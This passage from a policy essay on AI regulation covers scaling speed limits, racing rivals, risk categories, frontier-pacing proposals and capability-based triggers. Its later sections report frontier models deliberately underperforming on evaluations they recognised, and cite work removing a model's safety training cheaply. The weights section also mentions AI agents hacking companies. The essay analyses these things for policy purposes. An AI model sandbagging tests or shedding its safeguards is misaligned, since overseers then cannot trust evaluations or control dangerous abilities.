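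Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee. The regulator must allow for the possibility that the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't. In that case, no rule can do better than the regulator's own choice of scale, so no rule can guarantee more than that.

The second step is to show that the speed limit never does worse, on average, than the regulator's own choice. A company under the limit either scales up to it, which matches that choice, or stops short. Because the company is keener to scale up than society is, it stops short only when it has learned something discouraging or sees a strong reason to wait for more news, and any reason good enough for the company is good enough for society too. Stopping short can therefore only improve on the regulator's choice, on average.

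The limit also has a practical advantage over other rules with the same guarantee. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the limit is the only such rule the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. Under another rule, a company might slow down or speed up to try to push the regulator into changing it.

A hard limit is most useful when disasters are rare and severe. In the earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo describe a danger they call weak optimism. A company becomes slightly more confident with each month that passes without a disaster, so it keeps going, although a regulator with the same information would want to stop. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its system is dangerous, and that a dangerous system would cause a disaster in one month out of ten. After a year without a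 disaster, its estimate that the system is dangerous falls to about 11 percent. But if the danger appears only at a larger scale than the company has tried, it has learned almost nothing about that danger, and its new confidence is mistaken. A hard limit will stop such a company, while a tax may not.

One way to set a limit on growth is to base it on the feedback lag. Suppose a regulator needs 16 months to detect a problem and get companies to fix it, and wants exposure to no more than double in that time. It can then let a product double its users every 16 months, or grow about 68 percent a year. If the regulator could respond in four months, it could allow a doubling every four months, or eightfold growth a year, with the same protection. Companies that want to grow quickly therefore have a reason to support a well-staffed regulator.

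Legislators can fix the form of a speed limit years before anyone knows the right number, so it is a kind of prepared rule. It also needs far less foresight than a list of high-risk uses. But it guarantees only that the outcome will be no worse than what the regulator would have achieved alone, so the strength of the guarantee depends on what the regulator knows. An agency that knows little might hold a useful medical tool at a tiny scale for years or let a harmful one grow. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. Regulators can easily count pupils, but a limit on a model's capability would need a measure that engineers do not yet agree on.

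### Harms nobody notices

Feedback is less reliable in practice than in these models. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, everyone recognises the disaster when it arrives, so years without one are good evidence of safety. In Gans's model, a sign of harm is always correct. But when a biased hiring tool rejects job applicants, no such sign appears, and an official who treats the absence of complaints as evidence of safety will become more confident without good reason.

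Early use of AI can stop being worthwhile when harm is hard to detect. In the irreversible example above, using AI in half the economy was worth 0.10 because a harmful AI had a 50 percent chance of being detected. If that chance were only 20 percent, the same experiment would have a slightly negative value, and the planner should refuse it. The benefit of early use depends on someone looking for the harm, which is another reason to fund monitoring before allowing a product to spread.

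Trials can also miss harms that build up slowly. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for short-run effects that differ from long-run ones, so a trial reduces uncertainty but doesn't remove it. A regulator could therefore raise a speed limit in small steps even after good early results.

### More than one regulator

The models also assume a single decision-maker, although companies can choose among jurisdictions. *AI regulation*, an article on competition between regulators, describes how companies can share their profits with a jurisdiction that agrees to regulate them lightly. A speed limit in one country may therefore move the fastest growth to another. A limit on users in a country is harder to escape than a limit on development, because the company cannot move the users.

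Regulators in different countries may also collectively learn too little. Gans points out that when one country tries out a technology, the others learn from it too. The country that goes first bears all the risk, so each has some reason to wait for another to do it. Sharing test results and incident reports makes each experiment more useful, but it also gives countries more reason to wait. They could reduce the problem by dividing the experiments among themselves, as the EU could do with its national sandboxes.

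### Rivals who do not wait

A delay does more harm when a rival uses the time to get ahead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. By that measure, a country that pauses alone becomes less secure every month, however much it learns. Competition between companies can have a similar effect. The University of Chicago Harris School (2026) describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which each additional competitor leads every developer to spend a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety. But if one developer in the model credibly commits to going slower, the others slow down too.

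*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each choose how fast to advance their technology while safety research progresses at a steady pace. Once the leading company's technology gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the companies can hold back out of self-interest alone. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, and each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

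The danger depends on the more advanced of the two companies, which limits what one government can achieve. If a government freezes the leader's progress while a foreign rival is three months behind and still moving at full speed, the frontier stops advancing for only three months, until the rival overtakes the leader. The delay is useful if safety research catches up in the meantime or the rival's government joins the freeze. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the related argument that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Much depends on whether governments fear a shared disaster more than falling behind.

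Rival companies also face a feedback lag. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint becomes harder to sustain when a company can hide its progress until it releases a product, because the company can build up a lead before its competitor can respond. The longer the gap between building a model and revealing it, the larger that lead can be. Requiring companies to report the capabilities of unreleased models would shorten the gap, provided the rival could learn what the reports contained.

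## Which AI risks favour planning ahead

Delay is much more dangerous for some AI risks than for others, so the same government can sensibly regulate hiring software by learning from experience and still plan ahead for cyberattacks. Four tests help separate the two kinds of risk.

The case for planning ahead is stronger when harm spreads faster than regulators can respond, when people cannot undo it, and when small early cases give no warning. Early cases give warning only if they come before the large ones and resemble them. Bad brakes usually cause minor crashes before they kill many people, and each crash is evidence of the fault. With an engineered virus, there might be no such warning.

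The last test is whether the same failure can happen everywhere at once. Suppose 100 employers each use a different hiring tool, and each tool has a 1 percent chance of developing a serious fault in any year. On average, one employer a year has a faulty tool, and the others can learn from it. If all 100 share one tool with the same 1 percent chance, the average is still one a year, but in most years no employer has a faulty tool, and occasionally all 100 do. Ordinary software already fails this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, even though the company withdrew it after 78 minutes.

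The table applies the tests to five risks. The entries are judgements, backed by much better evidence for some risks than for others.

| Risk | How fast it spreads | Can people undo it? | Do early cases warn? | Does one failure recur? | What fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tools | Over months or years | The tool yes, the lost job rarely | Yes, if someone measures | Yes, where employers share a tool | Trial and error, with early record-keeping duties |
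| Companion chatbots | Over weeks or months | The product yes, a death no | Yes | Yes, with each update | Both |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Within hours or days | Partly | Sometimes | Yes, in shared software | Mainly prepared rules |
| Release of model weights | Within hours or days | No | Partly, from closed models | Yes, in every copy | Prepared rules |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Over months, perhaps faster later | Unclear | Yes, but they are hard to read | Possibly, through later models | Prepared rules |

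### Biased hiring tools

Researchers can look for bias in hiring software without harming applicants. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) put different names on real CVs and had language models rank them. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 percent of tests and names associated with Black people in 9 percent. A regulator can use trial and error here by running such a test, changing a rule and running the test again.

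The risk is most serious where many employers use the same software supplier. Derek Mobley, who says employers using Workday's software turned him down for more than 100 jobs, sued the company in 2023. In May 2025 a federal judge let other older applicants join an age-discrimination claim, but did not decide whether the software discriminates. Workday said in court filings that 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its software in the relevant period.

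Trial and error still needs a few fixed duties, because regulators cannot learn from records that nobody kept. New York City has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of some hiring tools since 2023. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The law leaves employers to judge whether it covers them, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the others broke it. Legislators could require every employer to keep data on its hiring tools from the start, then set limits on bias after seeing that data.

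### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot can gain millions of users within months, and at worst it can contribute to a death. A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters, and his mother sued the company that October. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025, 21 months after his death.

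Failures also reach every user at once. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made ChatGPT so agreeable that it praised plainly bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update within days. This failure was easy to reverse only because users noticed it and complained, and a lonely teenager may not complain about a chatbot that always agrees.

California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, combines planning with experimentation, though not explicitly. Operators must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, which legislators could know was wise without a trial. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. Nobody knows whether three hours is better than one, or whether reminders help at all, so this requirement would suit the kind of adjustable rule that Cohen and colleagues propose.

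### AI-assisted cyberattacks

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July also broke into a second company, Modal Labs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. He later suggested that developers might have to slow down to give society time to strengthen its defences.

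The attack did limited damage and gave a clear warning, so early cases can help with this risk. But the next attacker may be a criminal who reports nothing. An attack by hundreds of AI agents can end before a regulator has met to discuss it. A flaw in widely used software exposes everyone who runs it. Backups let companies restore damaged files but don't undo the theft of secrets.

AI also helps defenders. According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and its models found many of them. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. A prepared rule could require something similar of every developer. If testers found that a model could break into well-defended systems by itself, its developer would have to give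 the maintainers of important software a head start before releasing it. Regulators could then learn from experience how much time the maintainers need.

### Release of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor it or switch it off. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them on a public forum about a week later. Safety training offers little protection after a leak. *BadLlama* (Gade et al., 2023) reports removing it from a later Meta model for less than $200.

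Releasing a model's weights therefore fails the reversibility test more clearly than anything else in the table, so a regulator has to act beforehand. Regulators get some warning, because the most capable models usually appear first in closed form. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, where several leading developers publish their weights. If a closed American model shows a dangerous ability today, governments can reasonably expect a downloadable model to have it within a year or so. They can use that time to fix vulnerable software or tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA, although the gap could shrink.

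Open weights also have benefits. Outside researchers can examine the model directly, and small companies can build on it without depending on a supplier that may raise its prices. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it has "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". A requirement to test the most capable models before release would keep most of these benefits, but it would not remove a foreign model from the internet, so a country also needs defences.

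### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies now use their models to build better ones. In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, a model designs and trains its successor without human guidance, and the successor does the same. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks models cannot yet do this but could soon be able to.

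The best evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. If the pace stays doubled, a law that takes two years to pass will arrive after four years' worth of progress at the earlier pace.

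However, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) point out in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that most tests of AI research ability use tasks with answers that a computer can check. When they and their collaborators asked AI agents to conduct open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Models may therefore speed up only the parts of research that are easy to score, and people would still have to do the rest.

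It is unclear how fully a company could undo the effects of a faulty model. It can stop using the model, but the model may already have written code or chosen training data for the next one. This danger is plausible, though no such disaster has been documented. The company could build several more models before anyone finds the fault, so regulators would do well to have inspectors and the power to halt training before they know whether they will need either.

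### Proposals to pace the frontier

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking governments to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one now. The request is close to radical optionality, but it concerns specifically the power to pace automated AI development.

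Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must slow the growth of their models' abilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five parts, which Parekh summarises. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
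- The government or licensed outside testers would test the models and could block both release and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors do.
- Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
- Developers could not train or deploy models beyond set levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

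Unlike an ordinary delay, the wait caps the number of model generations per year. If each model must wait 60 days before it helps to build its successor, there can be at most six generations a year, however quickly the models work. A 90-day wait allows four. The rule therefore barely slows developers while new models take many months to build, but it restricts them more as AI shortens that time. It doesn't limit the size of each improvement, and someone has to define "significantly more capable". A developer could try to avoid the wait by releasing many improvements too small to meet that definition.

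As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait during which it may still use the new model for safety and security work. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart.

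Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait between generations of AI hopelessly inadequate and thinks developers should stop altogether. He supposes that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a decisive level, which he considers optimistic. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, and six of 60 to 90 days would add between a year and 18 months. Amodei rejects a full stop because he thinks authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and believes careful developers can build it safely.

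The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is a lighter and quicker arrangement made up of voluntary commitments. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work about a month before they have standards to audit against. This gap is a small problem if the standards are ready on time, but Europe's experience suggests they may not be.

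A binding American law is somewhat more likely than it was. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects the politics to shift when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, although the White House may still resist.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He means that established companies are asking for rules that will protect them from competition. In September he had told CBS News that safety was up to the developers and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he saw the alarm as a political manoeuvre by the largest companies.

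The suspicion is reasonable, because a rule that slows every frontier developer equally preserves the leader's lead. Embedded evaluators and licensed testers are also expensive, and a challenger would have to start paying for them just as it caught up.

Some details of the plan count against the charge of regulatory capture. A company that wanted protection would normally ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to shield it from lawsuits. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei rejecting both. Under Amodei's proposal, states could set stricter rules in most areas, and a company that obeyed the law could still be liable for harm it carelessly caused. The rules would also exempt small developers entirely. Capture could still happen later, when officials decide which companies count as near the frontier and which testers get a licence, so those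 decisions need published reasons and a right of appeal.

Anthropic has demonstrated a weakness in Sacks's alternative. Amodei thinks everyone should wait 60 to 90 days, yet his company adopted a 14-day wait when acting alone. The Straits Times attributes the difference to competitive pressure. If safety is left to developers, each will have a reason to choose the shorter wait.

### Institutions and resilience

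Kapoor and colleagues object more fundamentally to this focus on slowing the technology. They agree that AI will transform society and keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations change slowly, and that this will limit the pace of AI's effects more than the models' abilities will. Even if AI designs a promising drug in an afternoon, doctors still need years of clinical trials to find out whether it works. Two of them had developed the idea in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI to electricity and the internet.

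If Kapoor and colleagues are right, regulators have more time to learn than they would expect from the models' test scores, because hospitals, schools and personnel departments will adopt AI unevenly over many years. Officials can correct the rules during that time. Kapoor and colleagues do not want to protect existing institutions from change. In the drug example, they would ask how to make trials faster without making them less reliable.

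They also think that governments neglect resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that making models safer or restricting access to them will be enough. A hospital that keeps offline backups and can run on paper for a week is better protected against attackers, whichever model they use.

Slow institutions are less reassuring when the person causing harm does not need their cooperation. A hospital may take years to replace old software, while a criminal can use a new model on the day it appears. An AI company that uses its own models for research also has few outside institutions to slow it down. Slow adoption is therefore a strong reason for reassurance about hiring tools, but a much weaker one for cyberattacks and AI research, where slow institutions delay the defence more than the harm.

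Resilience is a form of planning ahead, since a hospital must buy its backups before an attack. Its great advantage is that it requires little foresight, because a legislator can fund backups without knowing which AI model will be dangerous, or when.

### The forecasting record

Most other plans depend on forecasts, and recent forecasts of AI progress have been poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

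Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress in mathematics. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

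Other forecasters overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, describes AI research becoming almost fully automated within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. In the scenario, models were to score 85 percent on a well-known programming test by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo work at the organisation that published the scenario, so they were grading their own work, but they still reported that it had been too fast.

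Todd's examples cover one period and largely reflect one surprise, a faster trend since 2024 that many people expected to fade. The dozen wrong forecasts are therefore not independent pieces of evidence, and they do not show that forecasters will always underestimate the speed of AI progress. Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little effect on overall economic output and employment by now, which supports Kapoor and colleagues.

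The danger for legislators is relying on forecast dates to time rules. A legislator who used Todd's forecast to time a rule for models that score above 90 percent on FrontierMath would have acted more than three years late, even though Todd expected faster progress than most. One who relied on *AI 2027* would have acted somewhat early. Acting early usually does less harm than acting late if the rule only requires a company to prepare, but it can do a lot of harm if the rule bans something useful.

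### Triggers based on what models can do

A prepared rule does not need a start date, because it can take effect when testers observe a specified ability. For example, a rule triggered by a score of 90 percent on FrontierMath would have taken effect in 2026, regardless of when anyone had predicted that score.

Some forecasting remains, because safeguards take time to put in place. Let D be the level at which an ability becomes dangerous, L the number of months needed to respond and d the number of months in which the ability doubles. The trigger should then be no higher than

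D / 2^(L/d)

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. If that length doubles every four months and safeguards take eight months to put in place, work on them should start when models can complete 10-hour tasks. This trigger means legislators have to forecast eight months ahead instead of several years, but they can still be wrong. If the length doubles every two months instead, models will reach 40 hours in four months and the safeguards will be four months late.

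Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts a more gradual method from banking, where regulators make banks hold more capital when their loans are riskier. An AI developer would accept stricter controls as its models became riskier. One of Mehta's measures estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

C × A × R

Here C is the computing power used to train the model, A is how far it can act on its own, and R is how many systems and people it can reach. A and R run from 0 to 1. Suppose a model with C = 100 and A = 0.8 is confined to a laboratory, where R is 0.05. Its score is 4. If the developer connects the model to the company's main software systems and R rises to 0.5, the score rises to 40, although the model has not changed. The developer would then need tighter network restrictions or more outside audits.

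Mehta would base the ordinary level of control on recent trends, because companies can more easily manipulate a single pass mark. A dangerous test result could still lead to tighter controls immediately. Mehta also wants regulators to add up the risks across companies, since a trick that defeats one developer's safeguards may work on similar models elsewhere. Adding up the risks addresses the fourth test directly, which reviewing one model at a time cannot do.

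### When the measurement fails

All of this depends on the tests. The title of METR's November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Lorica reports that the estimate that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. If a law had required a halt once AI doubled the speed of research, Anthropic and the regulator could each have cited a credible analysis to support its position.

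Secrecy makes such disputes harder to settle. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its team had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning. A law could give a regulator confidential access to the full evidence.

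Models can also underperform on tests deliberately, and Mehta cites research in which frontier models did so on evaluations they recognised. This makes extra tests less useful. If a test misses a dangerous ability 30 percent of the time, three independent tests will all miss it only 2.7 percent of the time. But if the model recognises all three and holds back on each, three tests are no better than one. Testers with access to a model's internals have a better chance of catching this, so Mehta counts each hour of their work in full and each hour of only sending the model questions as a fifth of an hour.

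The rule should therefore state in advance what happens when the tests give no clear answer. For weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, legislators could require the safeguard unless testers show that the model is below the threshold. This would protect the public when testing fails and give developers a reason to help improve the tests. It would also delay some harmless models, perhaps many if the tests keep getting worse, so developers would need a quick appeal and a less burdensome option, such as releasing the model to a limited group of users. The opposite default makes more sense for a hiring tool. An employer could use it while the evidence was unclear, provided the employer kept the records needed to check later whether it was fair.
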